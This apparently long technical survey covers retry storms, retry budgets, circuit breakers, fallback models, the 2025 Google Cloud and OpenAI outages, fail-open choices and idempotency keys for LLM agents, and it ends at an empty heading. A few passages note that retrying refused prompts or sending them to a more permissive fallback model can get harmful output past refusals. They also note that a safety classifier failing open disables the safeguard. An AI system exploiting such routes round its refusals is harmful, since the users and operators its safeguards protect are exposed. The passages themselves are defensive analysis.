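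Huang and colleagues give the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program briefly reduces its capacity to 600. Clients begin to retry, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

By the same reasoning, the vLLM server was vulnerable before the pulse began. With four attempts per call, any load above a quarter of capacity can sustain an overload once every attempt fails. With three attempts, the default in OpenAI's SDK, the threshold is a third of capacity. Few operators would leave an expensive GPU more than two-thirds idle to avoid this risk. Huang and colleagues observe that operators choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is more efficient.

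"Metastable Failures in the Wild" describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Twenty-one came from a search of hundreds of public incident reports, and the other came from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55% of them. Many lasted 4 to 10 hours. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge whether some of the failures were metastable.

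Retries are only one of the effects that can sustain an overload. If a cache normally answers 90% of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests per second can support 3,000. If the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) examines metastability from cache pressure in servers that run agents.

Brooker (2021) welcomed the metastable-failure framework but thought its novelty was overstated, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of similar problems. Predicting such failures is still difficult. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to estimate when a service becomes vulnerable.

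### Retry amplification and retry budgets

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a formula for how much retries increase a server's load. If each attempt fails with probability p and the client makes up to n retries, the expected number of attempts per call is

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ

With up to three retries, a request takes an average of 1.11 attempts if 10% of attempts fail, 1.88 if 50% fail, and 4 if all fail. Retries therefore add little load when failures are rare. These figures assume a fixed failure rate, but in an overloaded server each wave of retries makes further failures more likely.

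Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how retries can make a small overload grow. A server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. A second later, clients retry those 100 and send another 10,100, so the server rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Even if new requests later fall to 9,000 per second, the server may not recover if rejecting a request takes significant work.

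Even if each call has a retry limit, the load can multiply several times when many calls fail together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of all traffic.

Google's *Handling Overload* combines both limits. A client makes at most three attempts per request, and it retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a server rejects most of its traffic, the load can grow to almost three times its original level under the three-attempt limit alone, but only to about 1.1 times with the 10% limit added. On the vLLM server, a 10% limit would keep the load after the pulse at about 0.66 of capacity instead of 2.4 times capacity, and the backlog would clear in roughly 535 seconds.

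The figure is 10% because a healthy service rarely needs more. A retry will probably reach a server with spare capacity if only a few of Google's servers are overloaded, but it is likely to fail too if most of them are. Google's servers can also return the error "overloaded; don't retry", which clients pass up to their own callers.

Few programmers seem to follow this advice. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular Python projects on GitHub and found 113 retry configurations in 23 of them. Only one of the 113 used a random delay, and 31% retried immediately. Among those that stated a limit, 44% allowed more than five retries. The search missed retries in about a third of the projects it classed as having none, so these percentages describe only the retry code it found.

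#### Retry capacity as a shared resource

With a fixed budget, each client still decides on its own whether to retry. Mehan and Saluja propose treating retry capacity as a shared resource, with a budget that depends on the state of the service. The budget starts at 20% of normal load. Every second, the system halves it if more than 30% of recent requests have failed or if the server signals overload. If fewer than 5% have failed, the budget rises again. While the server signals overload, clients make no retries.

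The adaptive budget was tested in a simulated chain of five services. When three of them failed together, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries, 41.5% with ordinary retries and 54.9% with the adaptive budget. The budget avoided most of the harm from retries, but it did slightly worse than no retries in all three scenarios, so the simulation doesn't show a benefit from retrying.

Each simulated service could handle 1,000 requests per second and normally received 500. Retries raised the peak load by a factor of at most 1.34, to about 670, which should have left spare capacity. Mehan and Saluja attribute the lower success rate to competition for places in the queue, but it is hard to see why the queues would fill at that load.

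Zhang and Wang's Arolla, due to appear in 2027, also uses shared retry capacity. Each retry needs a token from a common supply, and the proxy issues fewer tokens as the service behind it degrades. *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries* (2026) gives important requests a larger retry budget than others.

*RetryGuard* (2025) instead suppresses retries during a prolonged mismatch between services. In tests on AWS, it reduced the size of retry storms by 98% and waiting times by more than 90%. The tests involved ordinary cloud services, where a request takes far less computation than a 12,000-token prompt.

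### Four remedies on the same server

Zhang and Wang also tested a retry budget, queue caps, request coalescing and delayed cancellation. The effects are easiest to see in a call that arrives at the end of the pulse, with 182 seconds of work ahead of it.

#### Retry budget

The proxy allows retries up to 10% of first attempts over the previous minute.

1. After 120 seconds the client gives up and sends a retry.
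2. The budget is already full, so the proxy refuses the retry and estimates how long the client should wait before trying again.
3. If the estimate is over 120 seconds, the client abandons the call. Otherwise it waits and uses another of its four attempts.

This restored service on all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the proxy refused about 94% of retries. But calls from the pulse did no better than when the server had no control (51.0–54.4% delivered, compared with 50.9–53.2%). Of the calls that arrived in the last ten minutes of the recovery period, 15–18% also never got an answer.

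Adding cancellation to the budget nearly eliminated the second problem. Few retries replaced the aborted executions, so there was room for new calls, and 99.1–99.4% of calls in those ten minutes got an answer within 120 seconds. About half of the pulse calls still failed.

#### Queue cap

A queue cap makes the server refuse new requests once it holds too many. Zhang and Wang set vLLM's cap at 100 executions, about 36 seconds of work. During the pulse, vLLM refuses most calls immediately, and a client retries within three seconds each time, so the client can use all four attempts in under ten seconds, long before the pulse ends.

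Service recovered as early as the definition allowed. In each run 477 calls failed, at most one of them from outside the pulse. About 41% of the pulse calls succeeded, compared with 52% with no control. A cap of 338, the number of executions the server can complete in 120 seconds, restored service in only half of the runs.

A cap at the proxy that served the newest requests first did better, delivering 93.3–93.8% of the pulse calls, though many were late. A call that arrives just before a lull gets a prompt answer, while older calls wait until their clients give up and retry, which puts them back in the queue as new requests. Zhang and Wang note that Facebook's services also switch to newest-first order when a queue forms, because the user who sent the oldest request may already have left.

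#### Request coalescing

With coalescing, the retry joins the work already in progress.

1. After 120 seconds the client gives up, but the execution stays in vLLM's queue.
2. The retry arrives within three seconds. The proxy recognizes the call from an identifier and its settings, and connects the retry to the existing execution.
3. vLLM completes the execution about a minute later, and the client receives the whole reply.

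The load remains at 0.6 of capacity because the retries create almost no new work. Every call from the pulse and the recovery period eventually got an answer on all three models, but nearly half of the pulse calls on Qwen2.5-7B took more than 120 seconds. The client must also keep trying.

#### Delayed cancellation

Immediate cancellation prevents coalescing. When Zhang and Wang combined the two, vLLM had already aborted each execution by the time the retry arrived, so the proxy connected no retries to running executions. vLLM aborted more than 6,000 executions per run, and service did not recover.

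In the next runs, the proxy waited 10 seconds after a client left before cancelling the execution. Retries arrived within three seconds, so 99.6% of them found an execution to join, and every call got an answer. These runs show that a delay makes coalescing possible again. The proxy never cancelled anything, so they don't show how well the method cleans up after clients that never return.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. They come from several groups of runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

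| Control | Cancellation | Service recovered | Pulse calls eventually answered | Calls in the last ten minutes answered within 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | No | 50.9–53.2% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Off | Yes | 51.0–54.4% | 77.5–82.0% |
| Retry budget | Immediate | Yes | 51.1–52.5% | 99.1–99.4% |
| vLLM queue cap of 100 | Off | Yes | 40.7–40.9% | – |
| Proxy cap of 100, newest first | Immediate | Yes | 93.3–93.8% | – |
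| Coalescing | Off | Yes | 100% | 83.0–89.5% |
| Coalescing | Immediate | No | – | – |
| Coalescing | After 10 s | Yes | 100% | 88.7–89.3% |

The best choice depends on whether a late answer is still useful. An agent two hours into a task may be unable to continue without a reply, so its operator would probably prefer coalescing. The operator of a chat service might prefer a budget with cancellation, because a person who has waited two minutes has often left, and this approach answers new users quickly. None of these controls takes the content of the prompt into account, so unless clients label their requests by priority, an agent's last step is as likely to be refused as a routine background job.

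An operator can combine a retry budget with coalescing, but the combination works better if the proxy looks for an existing execution before it checks the budget. In that order, the proxy refused no retries and every call got an answer. When it checked the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries per run, and over half of them could have joined an execution that still existed.

Coalescing also requires changes to ordinary clients. Every attempt at a call must carry the same identifier and reach the proxy that is handling the execution. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python library counts its retries but sends no identifier for the call. A programmer can add one as a header, which the library repeats with each retry. A related solution is OpenAI's background mode, which keeps generating a reply after the client disconnects and lets the client collect it later.

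### How far the results apply

The study is a preprint that tested one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. Most conditions had two to four runs. The prompts were random tokens with no conversation history. Large services spread calls over many servers, but the tests did not cover that setup.

The simulated clients also sent new calls at a fixed rate, whatever happened to the old ones. An agent normally waits for one reply before making its next call, so an overload slows the agents that cause it. This should make a lasting overload less likely, although a service with a constant supply of new users would benefit less.

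The 120-second timeout is much shorter than OpenAI's default of 600 seconds. At that default, the same loop would need about ten minutes of backlog, so a pulse at 2.7 times capacity would have to last almost six minutes. OpenAI's timeout also applies to each wait for more data, not to the whole reply, so a reply that arrives steadily, token by token, never reaches it. Operators who set shorter timeouts for agents are more exposed to this loop. Zhang and Wang cite a load test of vLLM on an H100 in which retries after an 8-second timeout increased the load by 35%.

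Their main finding depends less on these details than the percentages do. If calls arrive at 0.6 of any server's capacity and each is attempted four times, the load reaches 2.4 times capacity when every attempt creates work. The results also show why Google's advice to pass cancellations down to every server is incomplete for long prompts. Google also recommends retry budgets, and the vLLM tests suggest that a service needs to limit retries before cancellation can help.

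### Retries against a provider's rate limit

Most companies that use commercial models cannot change the provider's server, and they usually experience overload as rate-limit rejections. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) describes how three common ways of handling these rejections can tie up the caller's own system.

When the provider's SDK retries a request internally, the worker (the process or thread running the job) stays occupied for the entire wait. If one customer's jobs keep reaching the limit, they can occupy every worker and block other customers' jobs. For example, with 20 workers and 30-second waits, 20 rejected jobs from one customer stop all other work for 30 seconds.

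Some companies use a workflow engine, a program that starts jobs and tracks their progress, to limit how many requests they send per second. The engine controls how fast jobs start but doesn't check whether the provider accepts them. If it puts rejected jobs back in the queue with the same priority, they compete with new jobs and can cause a metastable failure. A company can also stay within its request limit and still exceed the provider's separate limit on tokens per minute. Ten requests with 12,000-token prompts use as many input tokens as 120 requests with 1,000-token prompts.

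Other companies send their requests through a gateway that retries for the application. This keeps the application's code simple, but the gateway keeps its connection open for as long as the provider asks it to wait. In all three arrangements, a customer who ignores the limit takes up workers in proportion to the number of retries allowed, no matter how few requests the provider accepts.

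## Circuit breakers between services and two cloud outages

When a provider is completely down, each call to it can occupy a worker until the timeout expires, even if the program never retries. A circuit breaker limits this waiting. It runs on the caller's side, records whether recent calls succeeded, and, once too many have failed, rejects new calls without sending them. Safety researchers use the same name for an unrelated training method that disrupts a model's internal activations.

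### Closed, open and half-open

The terms come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current and an open one doesn't. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a component that moves between three states:

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and records the result | Recent failures reach a threshold |
| Open | The breaker refuses it immediately | A timer runs out |
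| Half-open | The breaker passes on a few test calls and refuses the rest | The test calls succeed, or one fails |

Suppose a company's agents call a model server 10 times a second in total, through one shared breaker. The breaker checks the last 20 calls and opens when half of them have failed. It then waits 30 seconds and allows three test calls. If the server crashes and every connection fails at once, the sequence is:

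1. Ten calls fail within a second. They make up half of the last 20, so the breaker opens.
2. For 30 seconds the breaker refuses every call, about 300 in total. Each agent gets an error immediately and can try something else.
3. The breaker becomes half-open and sends the next three calls to the server.
4. If all three succeed, the breaker closes and clears its record. If any of them fails, it opens for another 30 seconds, the rule that *Circuit Breakers, Discovery, and API Gateways in Microservices* (2016) gives.

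In a ten-minute outage, the server receives about 70 calls instead of 6,000. However, normal calls may resume almost 30 seconds late if the server recovers just after a 30-second wait has begun. With a shorter wait, this delay is shorter, but the client makes more test calls to a server that is still failing. In Microsoft's library for .NET programs, the default wait is 5 seconds.

A server that accepts calls and never answers is more of a problem. With a 120-second timeout and no breaker, the number of calls waiting at any moment is

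10 calls per second × 120 seconds = 1,200 calls.

A program with 200 workers would have none left after 20 seconds, and its other work would stop too.

The breaker records a failure only when a call times out, so it can't prevent this first pile-up. It opens about 121 seconds after the server stops responding, with 1,200 calls already waiting. It then refuses new calls at once, and the waiting calls time out over the next two minutes. After that, the only calls that wait are the three test calls. With a 10-second timeout, the breaker would open after 11 seconds and only 100 calls would pile up.

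The size of the window matters when a server fails only some of the time. If 30% of calls fail at random, a window of 20 calls has a 4.8% chance of containing ten or more failures. At 10 calls a second, 20 new calls fill the window every two seconds, so the breaker will probably open within a minute and refuse calls, 70% of which would have worked. A breaker with a window of 100 calls would almost never open at that failure rate, but it would take five seconds to open after a crash.

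A breaker also needs enough calls to detect a problem. A single agent that calls a model every ten seconds would take 100 seconds to record ten failures, even if each call failed instantly. A breaker in a gateway that many agents share reacts much sooner.

In a simulation by Mehan and Saluja, a circuit breaker prevented the rise in load that ordinary retries caused when three services failed together. Across their three scenarios, the breaker's success rate was within about one percentage point of their adaptive retry budget's. They acknowledge that the breaker is simpler to build but prefer the budget because a breaker either passes all traffic or cuts it off. Suppose a server that can handle six calls a second receives ten and the breaker cuts off traffic. The breaker's three test calls then succeed because the server is otherwise idle, so the breaker lets all ten calls a second through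 and the server fails again. This cycle repeats, whereas a control that admitted six calls a second would keep the server working at capacity without overloading it.

### Envoy's cap on concurrent requests

Envoy, a widely used program that relays traffic between services, has a feature called circuit breaking that works differently. According to Envoy's *Circuit breaking*, the feature enforces limits, such as a maximum number of connections, so that excess traffic fails quickly. *Circuit Breaker Thresholds*, from the documentation for Pomerium, which uses Envoy, lists the default limits as 1,024 each for connections, queued requests and outstanding requests, and 3 for outstanding retries.

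These limits cap the amount of work in progress, regardless of whether earlier calls succeeded. In the example of the silent server, a cap of 1,024 outstanding requests is reached after about 102 seconds. Envoy then refuses new calls except when an earlier one times out and frees a place. It still sends the calls it accepts to the dead server, so up to 1,024 callers at a time wait two minutes and get no reply.

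The cap can also make Envoy refuse calls to a healthy model server. If each reply takes 60 seconds, a cap of 1,024 outstanding requests allows only about 17 new calls a second, and Envoy refuses the rest, even if the server could handle more. An operator who moves from ordinary web requests to long model replies therefore has to recalculate the cap. Envoy's closest feature to the three-state pattern is outlier detection, which temporarily stops sending traffic to servers that keep failing.

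### Slow replies, wrong answers and refusals

A circuit breaker depends on a clear difference between success and failure, which language models often don't provide.

Response time is a poor signal of failure because healthy replies vary widely in length. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds and a 4,000-token report takes 80. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, recommends setting timeouts slightly above the 95th percentile of response times and adjusting them from real measurements. If most requests have been for short answers, that might give a timeout of 30 seconds. When agents start requesting long reports, those calls time out. Once they make up half the traffic, the breaker opens even though the server is working normally.

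Operators can reduce this problem by giving long and short requests separate breakers. They can also time the wait for the first token and the gaps between later tokens, which depend much less on the length of the reply.

A circuit breaker normally counts a wrong answer as a success. If a faulty server returns fluent nonsense with the status code 200 (success), the breaker stays closed. A program can check whether the reply is complete and in the right format, and report a failure to the breaker if it isn't. It can't check most factual claims this way, so a breaker offers little protection against a model that has become less accurate.

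*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for agents that run on small language models. EffGen keeps a separate three-state breaker for each model provider, so one failing provider doesn't disable the others. It also limits how many calls to one resource can run at once. For testing, developers can inject six kinds of fault, including slow or partial responses and malformed data. The same random seed produces the same faults, so a developer can repeat a failed test exactly.

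EffGen retries only after rate-limit errors and temporary faults. It never retries a model's refusal, a failed login or an invalid request. A refusal is already an answer, and repeating the request could lead the model to comply. If a model wrongly complies with a prohibited request in 1% of independent attempts, three automatic retries raise the chance of at least one harmful reply to about 4%.

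Refusals shouldn't count toward a breaker's threshold. If they did, one user who sent ten prohibited requests in a row could open a shared breaker and cut off everyone else.

Srivastava and colleagues report that, in their own evaluation runs, EffGen recovered automatically from 97.9% of network timeouts but only 74.5% of errors in generating a reply. They attribute the high rate for timeouts to simple retries. Both rates combine all of EffGen's recovery methods, so they don't measure what the circuit breaker contributed.

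### Fallback models

When a breaker is open, the calling program gets no answer unless it has a fallback. *Resilient Microservices* gives the example of a shop that shows slightly outdated prices while its pricing service is down. Programs that use a language model usually switch to another model, whose answers may differ in ways that the calling program doesn't check.

The switch can be invisible to that program. With EffGen's server, an operator can define "gpt-4" as another name for a local Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. Programs that request "gpt-4" then continue to run without code changes. But the replacement may make more mistakes, format its tool calls differently or refuse different requests. It may also accept less text. If a conversation is 50,000 tokens long and the replacement's limit is 32,000, the program has to shorten the conversation or stop.

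A fallback can lose the conversation. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a voice agent whose provider failed for eleven seconds. The program switched to a second provider, which returned a normal reply with status code 200. But the new model had received none of the earlier conversation, so the user had to start again.

To measure this, Pandey and Singh planted facts such as invented names early in conversations, simulated a provider failure, and then asked the fallback model about those facts. Another language model judged the answers. When the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, the fallback model recalled the fact in 99.2% of 750 failures. When the gateway forwarded only the user's latest message, recall was close to zero.

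The second result follows from the setup, because a model can't recall a made-up name it never received. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells a gateway, present this version as the standard industry method. By their own description, though, the popular gateways LiteLLM and Portkey forward the failed request unchanged, and in the common chat format that request already contains the full conversation. The problem mainly affects systems in which the failed provider stored the conversation or the gateway removes part of it. The test also measures only recall, so a score of 99.2% doesn't show that the new model would make the same decisions as the old one.

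In a stress test with 100 simultaneous conversations, the main provider failed and all the conversations moved to a fallback provider with a strict rate limit. The clients retried at fixed intervals, which kept them permanently over the limit, so the fallback failed as well. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem. An operator who relies on a fallback therefore needs enough quota there for the full load, or a rule for which requests to drop.

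A fallback for outages should not also handle refusals. If a program sends each refused request to a second model, users can get whatever the more permissive model allows.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Service Control disrupted dozens of Google Cloud products worldwide. Service Control checks that each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. Google published a detailed account, which Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduced on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). All times are Pacific.

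1. On 29 May, Google added code for a new quota check and rolled it out one region at a time. The code didn't handle missing data properly and had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually. The rollout revealed no problem because no existing policy triggered the new code.
2. At about 10:45 on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds.
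3. Service Control tried to use the missing data and crashed. After each restart it read the same policy and crashed again.
4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the faulty check everywhere, and smaller regions began to recover.
5. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all read the policy database at once and overloaded it. Google slowed the restarts and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

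The gradual rollout of the code gave little protection because the data that triggered the bug reached every region almost at once. Google has since promised to distribute such data in stages and to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags.

The lack of randomized backoff lengthened the outage but didn't cause it. Google acknowledged that Service Control didn't have this backoff, which would have spread out the restarts. In its preliminary report, Google (2025) gave 12:48 as the recovery time for all other regions and 13:49 for us-central1. The overload therefore added at most about an hour of disruption, and probably less, since a large region might have taken longer to recover anyway.

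The overload in us-central1 resembles a metastable failure, because it continued after engineers had turned off the faulty check. A circuit breaker on the database reads would have helped only if each copy waited a different length of time before its test call. Otherwise, if thousands of breakers opened together and all waited exactly 30 seconds, their test calls would also reach the database together.

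Google's list of affected products included the Vertex Gemini API, through which companies call Gemini models, and Vertex AI Search. It also included Dialogflow and Agent Assist, which companies use for chatbots and call centers, and services for speech recognition and document processing. The fault was in the checks that requests must pass before reaching these services, so a model could be working normally while customers received errors. Google said that virtual machines already running were unaffected, so an agent on one of them could continue its local work but might fail whenever it called Gemini.

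Some AI services took longer to recover. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, shows that Vertex AI Online Prediction was still returning errors for some models at 16:13, more than two hours after the main incident ended. Pingoru lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes, while Google's preliminary report gives three hours.

Customers with a circuit breaker could have switched to another model during the outage, but only if the fallback didn't also depend on Google Cloud. A second model on Vertex AI could have failed in the same way as the first, and so could a gateway on Cloud Run, a Google service for hosting programs that was also on the list. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Google's status page was down too, which delayed Google's first public notice until about an hour after the crashes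 began.

### OpenAI, 9 July 2025

A smaller outage at OpenAI also began with a change to management software. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), a faulty code change reached one of its control plane clusters on 9 July 2025, between 2:10 and 3:05 p.m. Pacific time. A control plane assigns jobs to servers, while other software processes users' requests. This cluster was mainly for low-priority work, but it also managed some servers that handled customer requests. Requests to gpt-4.1-mini failed more often for about 20 minutes, and errors in ChatGPT's search feature rose sharply for about 35. OpenAI ended the incident by undoing the change.

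OpenAI then listed a "circuit breaker mechanism" among the improvements still in progress. It is meant to protect services from "large-scale unintended changes", but OpenAI gives no further details. The phrase suggests a limit on how much the control plane can change at once, rather than a breaker that stops calls to a failing service. For example, if a faulty program tried to shut down 400 of 1,000 model servers, such a mechanism could halt the shutdown after the first 50 until an engineer approved the rest. The limit would apply whatever had caused the faulty instruction.

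An ordinary circuit breaker on the customer's side might have missed this outage. Suppose gpt-4.1-mini received 20% of a company's calls to OpenAI and all of them failed. A breaker that covered the whole provider would record a failure rate of 20% and stay closed at a 50% threshold. If the model received 60% of the calls, the breaker would open and also block calls to OpenAI models that still worked. A separate breaker for each model avoids both problems, but each has fewer calls from which to measure a failure rate.

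### Failing open and failing closed

In Google's outage, a quota check blocked customers who were within their quotas. The designer of any such check has to decide what should happen when the check breaks. A system fails open if it then lets requests through unchecked, and fails closed if it refuses them.

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that a failed check would no longer stop it from serving requests. The promise was part of a list of planned work, so it isn't evidence that Google has finished the change. Service Control handles authorization as well as quotas. Failing open on a quota check would use some computing power, but doing so on an authorization check could expose private data. Separating the checks would let Google treat the two differently, but Google hasn't specified in its account which checks will fail open.

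The choice depends on how often the check would have refused a request and how much harm each mistake does. Let b be the share of requests the check would have refused, H the average harm from letting one of them through, and V the average loss from refusing a legitimate request. Failing open is better when

b × H < (1 − b) × V

In a hypothetical service, a quota check would refuse 1% of requests. Each excess request costs 5 cents in computing, and each refused legitimate request costs 2 cents in lost business. Failing open therefore costs an average of 0.05 cents per request, while failing closed costs about 2 cents. If the check is instead a safety classifier that would refuse only one request in 100,000, but letting that request through does a million dollars of harm, failing open costs an average of $10 per request, 500 times as much as failing closed. A rare danger can therefore outweigh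 the inconvenience of refusing everyone else's requests.

The formula assumes that b stays the same during the outage. Attackers can change b if they discover a security check is down or can crash it themselves. The case for failing closed is therefore stronger than the normal refusal rate suggests when a check protects against deliberate misuse. But if the check fails closed, anyone who can crash it can also stop the whole service.

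| Check that breaks down | If requests go through | If the system refuses them | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer quota | Some customers exceed their share | All customers lose the service | Open, with a cap on total load |
| Authorization | Strangers may reach private data | Legitimate users can't log in | Closed |
| Sandbox for a coding agent | Commands run with the user's full access | The agent stops working | Closed |
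| Classifier for dangerous requests | The model may give harmful help | Harmless requests fail too | Closed where the possible harm is severe |

The cap in the first row is necessary because quotas also protect servers from overload. If a quota check fails open and there is no other limit, the servers could become overloaded, causing another outage. A simple cap on concurrent requests, like Envoy's, works without the central quota database.

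Some systems can avoid an all-or-nothing choice. A quota check could keep using the last valid policy when it can't read the new one, which would have helped in Google's outage. While its reviewer is down, an agent could continue to read files but wait before deleting anything. But a system that keeps using old permissions needs a time limit on them, or a person who has lost access could still use the system throughout a long outage.

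When a circuit breaker in front of a safety classifier opens, the program gets no verdict, so the programmer must decide in advance whether to send the user's request to the model anyway. Programmers often let a program continue after an error from an optional service, but doing that here would turn off the safeguard whenever the classifier was overloaded. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a monitoring service announced in November 2026, fails closed, meaning that research jobs' requests for model output are refused when the service is unavailable.

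### Fail-safe plans under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't prescribe circuit breakers or a general choice between failing open and failing closed.

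The duty does not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The postponed requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into other products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, standalone systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, while the products include medical devices and machinery.

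During an outage, a system that screens job applications could hold them until it recovers or send them to a human recruiter. Passing or rejecting every applicant would not be a sensible fail-safe plan. A fallback model would need more preparation, because Article 15 also requires developers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the fallback model is less accurate than the main one, the declared accuracy may not apply to decisions made during an outage.

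## When the model decides whether to retry

An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $40, and the call times out after 30 seconds. The service may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have charged the customer and sent a reply that got lost. The agent gets the same error in all three cases, so retrying may charge the customer twice and giving up may leave the customer uncharged.

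Most of the retries described so far followed rules that a programmer had written into a client or proxy. An agent's model can also request the same tool call again, check whether the payment exists, try another tool, or tell the user that the payment failed.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label for one intended action, which lets a server recognize a repeated request. For the $40 charge, it works like this:

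1. Before the first attempt, the agent framework creates a key, such as "invoice-1042", and sends it with the request.
2. The service stores the key together with the result of the charge.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't charge the customer again. If the first request is still running, the service connects the second one to it.

The first attempt must include the idempotency key. If only the retry includes it, the service can't match the retry to the first attempt and makes a second charge. Services may also delete keys after a set time, such as 24 hours, and a later retry counts as a new request.

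Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, list the outcome of each choice. For the payment, the number of charges would be:

| Agent's choice | Service never ran the request | Request still in progress | Charge made, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the same key gives exactly one charge in every case, so the agent doesn't need to find out which case it is in.

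### Checking before a retry

Without a key, the obvious precaution is to look up the payment and retry only if it isn't there. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 runs, using nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions normally told the agent to carry out every action exactly once.

When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. But when the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. They usually checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again.

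Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes. If the original request was lost, the agent has to resend it within that time. If the request is only delayed and takes effect after eleven minutes, every lookup the agent makes returns the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and the customer pays twice.

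Waiting works if the delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour worked in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys and the software attached them, 94% of runs succeeded and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

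If the network delivers one request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for duplicates. The strongest models had duplicates in 74% of these runs.

In the original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed protection accepted a key. Once all eleven did, the agents used keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

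### RetryBench

Liu and colleagues tested whether models choose the right key when a prompt contains two. They collected 1,728 decisions on four synthetic software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. In each, a call had timed out and a lookup had found nothing.

The first experiment produced 960 of the decisions. The prompt included the original key and stated that the service would merge requests with that key, but that a different key would not prevent a duplicate. It also stated that the lookup could be out of date. The model could retry with or without a key, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved.

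Some prompts had one more line, which showed a second, invalid key. The researchers varied only the description of that key. GPT-5.6 Luna made these choices in 40 decisions per version:

| Description of the extra key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
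| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions for each version. Luna used it in 27 of 120 decisions with three similar descriptions of a "recovery key", compared with 113 of 120 with three neutral descriptions, so its result was not due to a single phrase.

In the "unrelated" version, Luna caused no duplicates but left almost half of the tasks unresolved when a safe retry was available, a failure that a count of duplicates would miss.

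The second experiment covered the other 768 decisions. It offered no key, and the researchers changed the order of the choices. Terra and GPT-5.4 were 17 to 27 percentage points less likely to retry when "retry" came first, although the order has no bearing on whether a payment went through. Liu and colleagues don't count either choice as an error because the prompt didn't explain how reliable the lookup was.

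The models answered with reasoning set to "none" and a 256-token limit, so Luna might do better with time to reason. The researchers also chose the phrases themselves, and real prompts may rarely include a misleading key, though they suggest one could enter a prompt through a tool's log or a retrieved example.

The first experiment is still a good reason not to let the model choose the key. The correct action was the same in every version, and a program that stored the key with the original request would have taken that action every time. Even Sol, which made no errors in 160 decisions, could have a true error rate of almost 2%, or nearly 200 mistakes in 10,000 timed-out payments.

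Instructing a model not to repeat actions helps prevent duplicates, but it doesn't replace an idempotency key. When Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once, the share of runs with duplicates rose from 12% to 22%, counting only runs in which a prompt check could have prevented them. Most of the increase came from weaker models.

### Tool faults in three agent frameworks

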